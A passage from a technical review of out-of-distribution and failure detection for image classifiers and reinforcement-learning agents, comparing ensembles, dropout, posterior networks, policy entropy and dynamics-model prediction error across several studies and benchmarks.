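Larger models improve detection. Among unfamiliar images chosen to resemble ImageNet, the share that passed as familiar fell from 83% for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, to 56% for ViT-G/14, a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data.

Li and colleagues argue that this progress can't remove the underlying problem. To estimate the best any method could do with a network's features, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, although a more flexible classifier might have come closer. Real detectors did worse because they had no way to identify which features would matter. Selecting the best features for one collection of unfamiliar images improved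 detection on that collection but worsened it on others.

Training a network to be uncertain on a sample of outliers helped with most new classes, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar kinds of object. An agent trained this way would give better warnings but act worse under harmless changes.

Li and colleagues argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem, even though such estimates are supposed to ignore mere ambiguity. If a model had unlimited data from the familiar classes, its parameters would be known exactly, and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian linear classifier, which estimates uncertainty about its own parameters, to the fixed features of a pretrained network. As the training data grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse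 and approached that of a classifier with no epistemic estimate.

How strong this argument is depends on the kind of model. If the model is a straight line, enough points between 0 and 1 determine its slope and intercept, so it predicts the value at 100 with certainty, even if the true curve bends in between. A flexible curve could fit the same points and take almost any value at 100, so the uncertainty there would remain, as in Young's two-region case. The classifier in the experiment was linear, like the straight line. Networks trained from scratch are far more flexible, and only tests on trained agents can show whether an ensemble of such networks still disagrees in new situations.

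Some researchers are more hopeful about epistemic estimates. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports that a network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, as well as to single classes, detects OOD inputs better than traditional approaches. Li and colleagues could accept that result, since they agree that some methods raise benchmark scores, but they deny that such gains make uncertainty about labels a test of where an input came from.

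Their evidence comes from supervised models, mostly image classifiers, rather than agents. The argument applies most directly to monitors that use a policy's action probabilities, because these are spread over a fixed list of options, like a classifier's probabilities over labels. Measuring disagreement between networks' Q-values can avoid a false alarm when two actions are equally good, but it still misses an object that all the networks ignore, because the object doesn't change their Q-values.

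### What familiar data cannot teach

Another approach is to model the familiar inputs themselves and flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues show how this can go wrong when each input is a single number. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Flagging improbable inputs therefore has an AUROC of 0.86, while treating higher numbers as less familiar gives 0.92. But the second rule only works if the unfamiliar inputs are known to be higher. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.08.

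Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the general problem of learning a detector from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best achievable error as its data grow, whichever world in a given set of possible worlds is real. If the set includes every possible world, familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and no algorithm succeeds. Even without overlap, detection using standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

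Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap and the detector can take any form. A finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar data.

They also identify assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more data it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, it is also sufficient to assume that the probability density of either group varies smoothly enough.

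There might be a gap between ordinary cars and some strange new vehicle, but there is none between day and night, because the light fades continuously at dusk. An engineer therefore has to assume what kind of shift to expect, and the training data can't confirm that assumption.

### Predicting failure instead of novelty

These limits matter less if a monitor doesn't have to detect novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real purpose is to catch a model's errors, whatever causes them. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right and call all other inputs "out-of-model-scope".

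An image classifier illustrates the difference between an input being out-of-distribution and a prediction being wrong. The classifier is 93.7% accurate on its normal test images, but as the images are brightened in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Each prediction is either right or wrong, but there is no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution.

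Given 1,000 normal images and 1,000 from the first brightening step, a perfect novelty detector would flag exactly the brightened ones. At those accuracies, the classifier would make 63 errors on the normal images and 196 on the brightened ones, so the detector would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%. It would also reject 804 correct predictions, making about four out of five alarms unnecessary.

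Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. When the images showed new classes, it missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed even more when the images were distorted or altered by an attacker to cause errors. Among six real monitors they compared, the best at detecting novelty was not always the best at detecting errors. Similarly, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that methods known for better OOD detection did not necessarily detect more errors on familiar kinds of image.

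This reply defends the alarm but drops the claim that a high score means the situation is unfamiliar. The score only has to be associated with failure. An alarm at a familiar junction that the agent handles badly is then correct, while an alarm over a harmless new background is false. A high AUROC for distinguishing old situations from new ones is therefore not evidence of safety until someone compares the same scores with failures.

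"Shift detection" is the wrong name for most uncertainty alarms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that an unusual value inside a model or in its output may come from an unusual input or from the model misreading an ordinary one. They reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input independently of the model. Their OOD monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft checks simple image properties such as brightness and saturation. They class ensemble methods as out-of-model-scope monitors, and hold that researchers should judge the alarms from these monitors against whether the model was correct.

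Other things could also be monitored for this new purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that a prediction relies on are present, because the model can output a number with high confidence even when they are absent.

Judging a monitor by whether it detects failures requires examples of failure. Guérin and colleagues consider these easy to get for classifiers, since every test image has a label. An agent's action usually has no label, and its consequences may take many steps to appear. The examples also include only failures that someone has produced or recorded, whereas novelty detection was appealing partly because it might cover failures nobody had thought of.

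Farid and colleagues avoid the need for labels by measuring a robot's performance directly. They count new conditions as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. Their robot arm learned to grasp mugs, with a cost of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, and a statistical guarantee put its expected cost on mugs at no more than 0.1, with 99% confidence. If its average cost over n new objects is c, and c is above 0.1, the chance of a result at least that bad when the new objects are no harder than mugs is at most

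exp(−2n(c − 0.1)²)

Suppose the arm fails to grasp three bowls in a row. Then n = 3 and c = 1, and the formula gives about 0.008, which is strong evidence of a harmful shift. In tests on a real arm, three bowls were enough for the detector to declare one. A new colour that didn't affect grasping wouldn't raise c, so it shouldn't trigger the detector. But the detector relies on failures that have already happened. That may be acceptable with bowls, but a drone may crash the first time it fails to detect a nearby tree.

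## Whether the agent's own uncertainty rises under shift

Unlike a detector that counts failures, an uncertainty alarm could in principle go off before the agent has failed. This requires training to lower the agent's uncertainty in familiar situations and leave it high in unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tested this mostly on value-based agents such as DQN, which choose actions by their Q-values. The results depend a good deal on which uncertainty estimator they added to the agent.

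### Dropout, heads and random priors

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The monitor runs the same state through the network many times, with different neurons off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

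This variance does not have to be small on familiar ground. Say a Q-value is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from the neurons of the last hidden layer. Dropout removes each contribution with probability p and scales up the others by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The variance is then

p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

With a dropout rate of p = 0.2 and two contributions of 6 and 8, the variance is 0.25 × 100 = 25, a standard deviation of 5. The formula doesn't include how often the agent has visited the state, so if training settles on contributions of 6 and 8, the variance is still 25 after a million visits. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns a separate p for each layer, which should help because the network can lower p as data accumulate.

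Ensembles avoid this problem but take more computation to train. A lighter version shares all the hidden layers, called the body, and splits only at the output into several heads, each with its own Q-values. A random mask decides which heads learn from which data point (the "bootstrap" in the name), and the variance across heads is the uncertainty estimate.

Sharing the body limits which states the heads can disagree on. Each head's output is a weighted sum of the body's features, so if all the heads agree on two familiar states, they also agree on any state whose features lie halfway between them, however unfamiliar that state is. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an ensemble that predicts what happens next from frozen features. On unfamiliar action sequences, the ensemble's error grew 2.6-fold by step 10, but its disagreement grew only 1.2-fold.

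A random prior network is supposed to keep the heads' outputs different where there is no data. Its weights are random and fixed, and the agent adds its output to the heads' outputs. Each head learns whatever correction makes the sum right. If the prior contributes 3 to one head and −2 to another in a state worth 10, the heads learn 7 and 12, and both sums are 10. In an unfamiliar state the prior might contribute 5 and −4. If the heads still output 7 and 12, the sums are 12 and 8, and the monitor detects disagreement. The contributions have to differ between heads because adding the same number to every head would not change the variance. The method fails if the learned corrections happen to cancel the prior in unfamiliar states too. Random network distillation may have had a similar problem with new shades of grey in Breakout.

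### Distance from the training data

Deep kernel learning and posterior networks estimate uncertainty from where a state's features lie relative to the training data. Charpentier and colleagues built both into DQN agents.

In deep kernel learning, a neural network called the encoder turns the state into a list of features. A Gaussian process, which predicts by similarity to known points, then gives a mean and a variance for each action's Q-value. To save computation it compares the features with a limited number of learned reference points, 80 in the main experiments. In the simplest case, with a single reference point, no noise and a standard measure of similarity, the variance at distance d is

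1 − exp(−d²)

The variance is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. It levels off at 1, its value before any training. One drawback is that the method does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

A posterior network, or PostNet, is one of a family called evidential networks. It estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a state's features and turns that density into a count n, as if the agent had seen n similar examples. It then averages its own prediction with a vague prior that counts as one example:

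combined value = (prior + n × prediction) / (1 + n)

With a prior of 0 and a prediction of 10, the weighted average is 9.9 when n = 99 and 2 when n = 0.25. The parameter that sets the spread is averaged in the same way, and its prior is large, so the uncertainty returns to its prior level as the evidence approaches zero.

Theorems for both methods show that, under some technical conditions on the encoder, uncertainty approaches the level of the prior as almost any state is multiplied by larger and larger factors. Finite ensembles and dropout have no such guarantee. But the theorems are about extreme inputs, and camera images of an unfamiliar junction still have pixel values in the normal range. An encoder can also give a new object the features of a familiar one, as happened with dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' classifier, and then neither method would detect it.

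### Policy entropy

Many agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values to compare. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed using the entropy of the policy's action probabilities instead, in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reasoned that good play is mostly not random, so training should lower the entropy in the states it covers and might leave the entropy higher in other states.

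Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin. They trained 40 agents on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. The entropy of the policies did fall during training, but when used to tell the training levels from new ones, it had a median AUROC of only 0.63 for the finished policies. It scored 0.74 for the same policies after their first update, when they could hardly play. The researchers suspect that the early network still responds to general features of the image, while later training keeps those that matter for playing.

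If that is right, the fall in entropy wasn't confined to familiar levels. Entropy can also drop on strange inputs for a mathematical reason. When a policy gives two actions scores of 1 and 0, it chooses the first with 73% probability, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. In the simplest kind of network, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the scores by ten. The policy then chooses the first action with over 99.99% probability, and the entropy falls below 0.001 bits. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that policies built from standard networks become overconfident in this way on extreme inputs.

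### Moving the goal

The early evidence for bootstrap heads comes from two experiments by a group in Munich. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, with a wall down the middle. The agent started in the left half, earned 100 points for reaching a goal in the right half, and lost one point for each step that didn't reach it. They then tested the agents with the two sides swapped.

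Over 10,000 training episodes, the bootstrap heads' uncertainty fell in the original version and stayed higher in the mirrored one. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored version early on, but the order later reversed. Ordinary dropout was known not to settle as data accumulate, and concrete dropout did no better, although the group had expected it to.

In a follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) changed the environment gradually. They trained only on configuration 0 of the grid, with the start in columns 0 to 4 and the goal in columns 7 to 11. Each further configuration moved the start range one column right and the goal range one column left, until configuration 7 mirrored the original. They also used LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad.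 In training the pad was always in the upper left of the screen, and five further configurations moved it progressively towards the lower right. The agent received the pad's coordinates as part of its input.

The bootstrap agents, some with a random prior and some without, had ten heads on a shared body of two 64-neuron layers. The concrete dropout agents ran each state through the network 40 or 80 times. The monitor raised an alarm when uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average on training data, a rule that requires no examples of shifted data.

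For scoring, they used F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of shifted steps that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Estimator | F1 on the gridworld | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap versions generally scored higher on configurations further from training. The best LunarLander result came on the most distant configuration, from the version with a random prior. An F1 of 0.020 means that precision or recall, or both, was at most 2%.

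F1 can make a weak detector look better than it is. If half the steps come from the shifted environment, a monitor that raises an alarm at every step has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The bootstrap agents' lowest gridworld score, 0.674 on configuration 1, is hardly above that. However, that configuration was an odd test because four of its five start columns and four of its five goal columns also occurred in training. As a result, 64% of the column pairs were not new, and a good detector could reasonably raise no alarm on many steps that the experiment counted as shifted. By configuration 5, where the score reached 0.958, the column ranges no longer overlapped with those in training.

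All the agents had learned their tasks, and their returns fell as the changes grew. With bootstrap heads, average uncertainty rose with each configuration as average return fell, on both tasks. Dropout did not show this pattern. Its uncertainty dropped sharply between configurations 2 and 3 of the grid, even though the return also fell. These are averages over 30 runs per configuration, so they do not show whether the more uncertain runs within a configuration were the ones that failed.

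### Replacing the observations with noise

Charpentier and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They trained DQN agents to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), to swing up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and to land in LunarLander. Each agent had one of four estimators: dropout with 80 passes, an ensemble of 80 separate networks, deep kernel learning or a posterior network. They set four requirements:

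1. Epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
2. In training, an agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty learns from less experience than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
3. After training, epistemic uncertainty is higher in environments very different from the original.
4. An agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty generalizes better to altered environments than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

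Sampling from epistemic uncertainty is the Thompson sampling that bootstrapped DQN uses. Sampling from aleatoric uncertainty means drawing one possible outcome for each action from the range that chance allows, and taking the action with the best draw. For dropout, ensembles and posterior networks, the epistemic version learned faster and generalized better. (Deep kernel learning can't take part in this comparison because it doesn't separate the two kinds.)

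Dropout and ensembles did badly on the requirements that matter most for an alarm. Only the posterior network's uncertainty fell during training, while with the other methods it rose or failed to settle. To test detection, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every observation with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to the agent's actions. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network had very high AUROC scores, but dropout and ensembles detected the noise poorly. Varying the size of the CartPole ensemble from 10 to 80 networks made little difference. An ensemble that guided exploration well could therefore still be a poor alarm.

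Noise of this kind is an obvious anomaly, at least in CartPole, where an episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or about 0.26 radians. A random number with mean 0 and variance 1 falls outside that range 79% of the time, so most of the noisy observations contained a pole angle at which the episode would already have ended. A detector should catch that, but the test provides little evidence about realistic shifts, in which observations usually still make sense.

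Milder versions altered the states, the actions or the dynamics by varying amounts. The two methods based on distance from the data consistently gave higher uncertainty when the states were altered. Changed actions were the hardest for all four methods. If the agent chooses the left engine and the right one fires, neither the state nor the chosen action looks unusual at that moment, and only later states can reveal the fault. No theorem covers changed actions. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, the best of eight detectors for a jammed engine control estimated the density of states.

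### Why the ensemble results conflict

The two groups changed different things, so their results could both be right. In the gridworld, a separate input for each square records whether the goal is there. Squares in the far left never held the goal in training, so the weights attached to those inputs kept their random starting values. A goal in one of those squares would send a signal through these untrained weights into the network's body, and training never made the heads' outputs agree on such signals. Noise in CartPole arrives through the four inputs the network always uses. This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't account for LunarLander, where the inputs for the pad's position varied in training too.

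Architecture is a less promising explanation. Separate networks should be able to disagree about more than heads on a shared body can, yet the separate networks did worse. A random prior improved the LunarLander results, but the plain bootstrap heads did reasonably well without one.

The agents' training may partly explain the difference. The Munich group's bootstrap uncertainty fell as the agents learned, while Charpentier and colleagues' ensemble uncertainty didn't. Without that fall, uncertainty in familiar states differs little from uncertainty under shift. Their CartPole ensemble also didn't reliably keep its reward high when it explored by taking occasional random actions, and its members may still have disagreed about ordinary states. Thompson sampling made the rewards steadier, but the kernel and density methods remained better detectors in most settings, so unstable training probably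 doesn't fully explain the ensemble's weaker detection.

The choice of metric cannot explain everything either. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold and the proportion of shifted steps, so a monitor with an AUROC near 0.5 could still have a respectable F1. But dropout scored far below the bootstrap heads on the same tasks with the same measure, so the heads' advantage over dropout in those experiments was real.

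An early benchmark also suggests that the kind of shift matters. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical parameters such as gravity in CartPole and Pendulum (a pole swing-up task) and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They looked for altered versions in which the trained agent failed, and used those to compare three detectors: ensembles, dropout, and DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of neurons.

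The headline figures come from the best of several training runs, and an engineer without shifted data could not tell which run was best. When the CartPole pole was four times its normal length, the best ensemble had an AUROC of 0.993, but the five ensemble runs averaged 0.883 and the lowest was 0.826. DropConnect's average was nearly the same, at 0.880. On Pendulum, no ensemble run exceeded 0.619, and dropout did better. In Pong, the best ensemble reached 0.910 on moderately blurred images, compared with 0.707 for DropConnect, but both scored about 0.83 on the strongest random noise.

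A newer comparison found that a detector's performance can depend on the kind of shift. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, tested a dropout version of the Munich group's detector on four control tasks. It was fairly good at recognizing states the agent had rarely visited in training, but much worse at recognizing changed physics. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.376, so uncertainty was usually lower in the altered environment than in the normal one.

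| Study | Change | Ensemble or heads | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | position of goal or landing pad | mostly good | poor |
| Charpentier and colleagues | observations replaced by noise | poor | poor |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | CartPole physics | mean AUROC 0.77 to 0.88 | mean AUROC 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Pendulum physics | mean AUROC 0.57 to 0.60 | mean AUROC 0.61 to 0.68 |
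| Prashant and colleagues | rarely visited states | not tested | AUROC 0.755 to 0.877 |
| Prashant and colleagues | changed physical parameters | not tested | AUROC 0.376 to 0.669 |

Dropout's success with rare states may come from the size of the inputs rather than the rarity of the states. The rare states in that test included ones with high velocities. Larger inputs tend to produce larger contributions in the network, and the dropout variance grows with the square of those contributions, whether or not the agent has visited the state before. The test also compared rare states with unpredictable outcomes against common states with predictable ones, so it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

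Outside reinforcement learning, *probly* reverses Charpentier and colleagues' ranking. Its 2026 benchmark on ImageNet photographs found ensembles among the best at detecting very different images and posterior networks among the worst. Classifying photographs differs greatly from controlling a cart with four input numbers. But Charpentier helped invent the posterior network, and a ranking that does not hold in another group's tests is a weak basis for choosing an estimator.

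### Training critics to disagree

If the members of an ensemble don't reliably disagree in unfamiliar conditions, an engineer can train them to. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ensemble of critics, the networks that predict Q-values for a separate policy network. The method builds on domain randomization, which trains a robot in many simulated variants of its environment, for instance with different body masses, in the hope of covering the real one.

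Training normally moves a critic's prediction towards a target, which is the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Danesh and colleagues keep this rule for data from the normal simulator, the nominal environment. They also collect "repulsive" data from a simulator with altered parameters. On those data, a second term penalizes each critic for predictions that match its target:

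penalty = exp(−e² / 2δ²)

Here e is the gap between the prediction and the target, and δ = 0.01. The penalty is 1 when the gap is zero and 0.01 when the gap is 0.03, so a small error removes almost all of it. The formula pushes each critic's prediction away from its own target rather than directly away from the other critics' predictions, so the critics come to disagree only if their errors are in different directions.

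The procedure also needs a small dataset from the environment where the robot will work. If the critics' variance on those data exceeds a threshold, the engineers don't deploy the policy. They add the repulsive data to the normal training set, widen the range of simulated parameters to create new repulsive data, and train again. They repeat this until the variance on the small dataset falls below the threshold.

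Danesh and colleagues widened the range of familiar body masses for the simulated Ant robot in stages. After each stage, they checked whether the critics' variance separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones. Their method separated them at every stage. Of four other ensemble methods, two confused familiar and unfamiliar masses throughout. The third separated them well after the first round of extra training but rarely after the second, and the fourth did well only before any extra training.

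The procedure was then applied to ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using ten recordings of a safe default policy as the target data. A new policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body walked steadily in simulation, but the critics' variance was above the threshold for deployment. Widening the range to 3 kg brought the variance below the threshold. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and terrazzo for 60 seconds at a time, carrying a 3 kg load, without failing. Those trials used only the approved policy, so they don't show whether the rejected one would have failed.

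Danesh and colleagues also argue mathematically that a change in the environment's parameters must change the correct Q-values, and conclude that the ensemble's variance will detect the change. This doesn't follow, because the correct values can change while frozen networks keep making the same predictions, as they would if a heavier load had no immediate effect on their inputs.

Their procedure varied one parameter at a time, chosen by the engineers. The critics learned to disagree about unusual masses because the repulsive data contained them. This doesn't show that they would also disagree when the robot meets something nobody thought to randomize, such as a loose cable around one leg. Li and colleagues' image experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, since choosing features to suit one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

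## Changed dynamics: disagreement compared with prediction error

A monitor could detect a loose cable around a robot's leg even if no networks disagreed about it. When the robot tries to step forward, its leg doesn't end up where it normally would, and that mismatch can set off an alarm.

A monitor can detect changed dynamics with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The monitor can check a predicted state one step later, whereas it can't directly observe the Q-values that a value-function ensemble predicts. An ensemble of dynamics models therefore provides two possible detector scores. The monitor can compute disagreement, the spread of the predictions, before the agent acts, but it has to wait until afterwards to compute prediction error, the gap between the predictions and the state that occurred.

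### A jammed engine in a familiar state

Suppose a lunar lander is in an ordinary position and its policy commands the left engine, but the control has jammed and the right engine fires instead. Three dynamics models receive the state and the commanded action, a combination that was common in training. They predict sideways speeds of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49. The actual speed is 0.20.

Their disagreement, the average squared distance from the mean prediction, is about 0.00007. The smallest squared prediction error is (0.49 − 0.20)² = 0.084, more than a thousand times larger. The models agree but are all wrong because nothing in their input shows the jam. Training them on more data from a working lander would only bring their predictions closer together.

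Disagreement may still rise later if the fault sends the lander into positions it never reached in training. By then the monitor is detecting a consequence of the jam, and there may be less time to respond.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector on prediction error and named it the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. It has five networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over next states instead of a single state. At every step, the monitor draws 200 samples from each network's distribution and compares all 1,000 with the state that occurred. The score is the smallest squared error:

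score = min ‖s′ − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Here s′ is the observed next state and ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾ is sample k from network m. Taking the minimum keeps ordinary random variation from raising the score. If wind normally spreads the lander's speed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the networks have learned that spread, some sample will be close to whatever speed occurs and the score will stay near zero. With enough samples, one might also fall close to an abnormal outcome, but Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 samples per network.

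### One ensemble scored both ways

Haider and colleagues also tried the variance of the same samples as a detector score. The networks are identical and only the score differs, which makes the comparison unusually clean. They tested four simulated control tasks with severe changes such as heavier bodies, altered actions or an outside force.

| Task | AUROC of variance | AUROC of prediction error |
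|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Pusher (an arm pushing an object) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Reacher (an arm reaching for a target) | 0.48 | 0.89 |

On two of the tasks, variance was no better than guessing. They suspect that the networks often make similar, confident mistakes in abnormal states. (The variance also includes the randomness that each network predicts, so it isn't a pure measure of disagreement.)

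*Nothing to Disagree About* reports a more striking failure in a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. When the floor turned slippery partway through a run, the models' error in predicting the block's position grew 2.79-fold, while their disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of normal runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

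Unlike the lander's models, these had some evidence of the change, because each received the last three camera frames, which showed the block sliding further than usual. The researchers altered the frames and found that the models used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. The researchers therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, since its members would not use that evidence either.

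In familiar conditions, disagreement gave some indication of which steps were hard to predict. Its rank correlation with physical error one step ahead was 0.56. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and later error on data resembling the task policy's own behaviour, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour.

An agent can measure prediction error only after it acts. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, one step is 20 milliseconds, which may be an acceptable delay if the fault develops gradually, but not if a single action sends the robot over an edge. A planner also can't use prediction error to compare imagined actions, because those actions have no observed outcomes.

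### Nine faults on a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, compares the two scores on a wider range of faults. They trained one DQN policy to land reliably in LunarLander and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. They then ran the policy 20 times with each of nine faults, introducing the fault at step 166 of up to 500.

Five of the faults altered sensor readings, for instance by adding noise or a delay. The other four affected the flight itself. One jammed the engine control, another enlarged every change in the lander's state, a third did so only when the policy commanded the main engine, and the last enlarged the changes by a factor that grew gradually.

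PEDM had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement. With thresholds set to detect 95% of faulty steps, PEDM also flagged 37.8% of normal steps, and disagreement flagged 64.2%.

PEDM detected large faults much better than small ones. Its AUROC was 0.608 when every change in the lander's state was 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when the changes were 120% larger.

Yet PEDM was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its average detection delay, the number of steps from the start of a fault to the next alarm, was 271.9, compared with 131.6 for disagreement. Mittag and colleagues counted a run with no alarm as the full 334 remaining steps.

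The cause was PEDM's threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal steps. Most of the other detectors, including disagreement, used a high percentile instead. Suppose PEDM's score is usually about 1 on normal steps but reaches 12 during one awkward touchdown, which sets the threshold at 12. If a fault raises the usual score from 1 to 5, almost all faulty steps score higher than normal ones and the AUROC is close to 1, but PEDM raises no alarm until a step scores above 12.

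The results for individual faults fit this explanation. When every change in state was enlarged, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and an average delay of 297.3 steps. When the enlargement depended on the main engine, the average delay was exactly 334 steps, so the alarm never went off in time to count.

Haider and colleagues had already noticed the problem with using the maximum normal score as the threshold. On HalfCheetah, it gave an F1 of 0.60, while the mean normal score gave 0.83. HalfCheetah's episodes are 1,000 steps long, compared with 150 to 200 for the other tasks, so its validation data had more chances to include an extreme score. Collecting more normal data can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Prashant and colleagues instead use conformal prediction to set a threshold for transitions with a statistical guarantee.

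### Matched-time evaluation

A score that rises during every run can seem to detect a domain shift, as in the invented record of the icy drive. For example, a dynamics model's error may rise near the end of a landing because touchdown is harder to predict than steady flight.

Suppose a detector's score is 2 at step 100 of a normal run and 6 at step 300. In another run, a fault begins at step 166 but has no effect on the score, which is again 2 at step 100 and 6 at step 300. If we compare scores within the faulty run, the score is higher after the fault than before it. Matched-time evaluation instead compares the two runs at step 300, where both scores are 6, so it shows no difference.

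To measure the problem, Mittag and colleagues took normal runs and labelled the later steps "faulty". There was no fault, so no detector should have been able to tell the two parts apart. But in the July test, five detectors, including PEDM and disagreement, had AUROC scores between 0.64 and 0.68, and another reached 0.81. PEDM's average on the real faults fell from 0.935 to 0.874 after matching.

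The bias can also make a detector perform worse. In CartPole and Pusher, Haider and colleagues found that each run began with a short movement into a stable position. Detectors of rare states gave this normal movement their highest scores, so some had an AUROC well below 0.5.

Two runs matched by time step can be in different situations. If a jammed engine delays a landing, the faulty lander may still be in the air at step 300 when the normal one is on the ground. The comparison then includes everything the fault has led to, as Mittag and colleagues intended. It can only be used to test detectors, because a monitor in use has no fault-free run to compare against.

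### Six environments and sixty policies

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) followed this up in November with *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a much larger comparison of fifteen detectors in six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, a simplified Breakout and three simulated robots. They trained ten separate policies in each environment so that the ranking would not depend on one policy.

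When the group labelled the later steps of normal runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors again appeared to find a fault. The eight included PEDM and the group's own new method, but not disagreement. All the main results therefore use matched times.

The new method, ACTI, has a forward network that predicts the next state and a reverse network that works back from the next state to the previous one. Each gives a likelihood q for the observed transition, and the raw score is

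i = log q(forward) − log q(reverse)

A transition that is merely hard to predict should be hard in both directions, so the difficulty was expected to cancel out. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i is from its normal average at that time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
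| Disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |

ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen, but not because of its reverse network. A version with only the forward network and the same calibration and smoothing did not differ significantly from ACTI in AUROC (p = 0.42), and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

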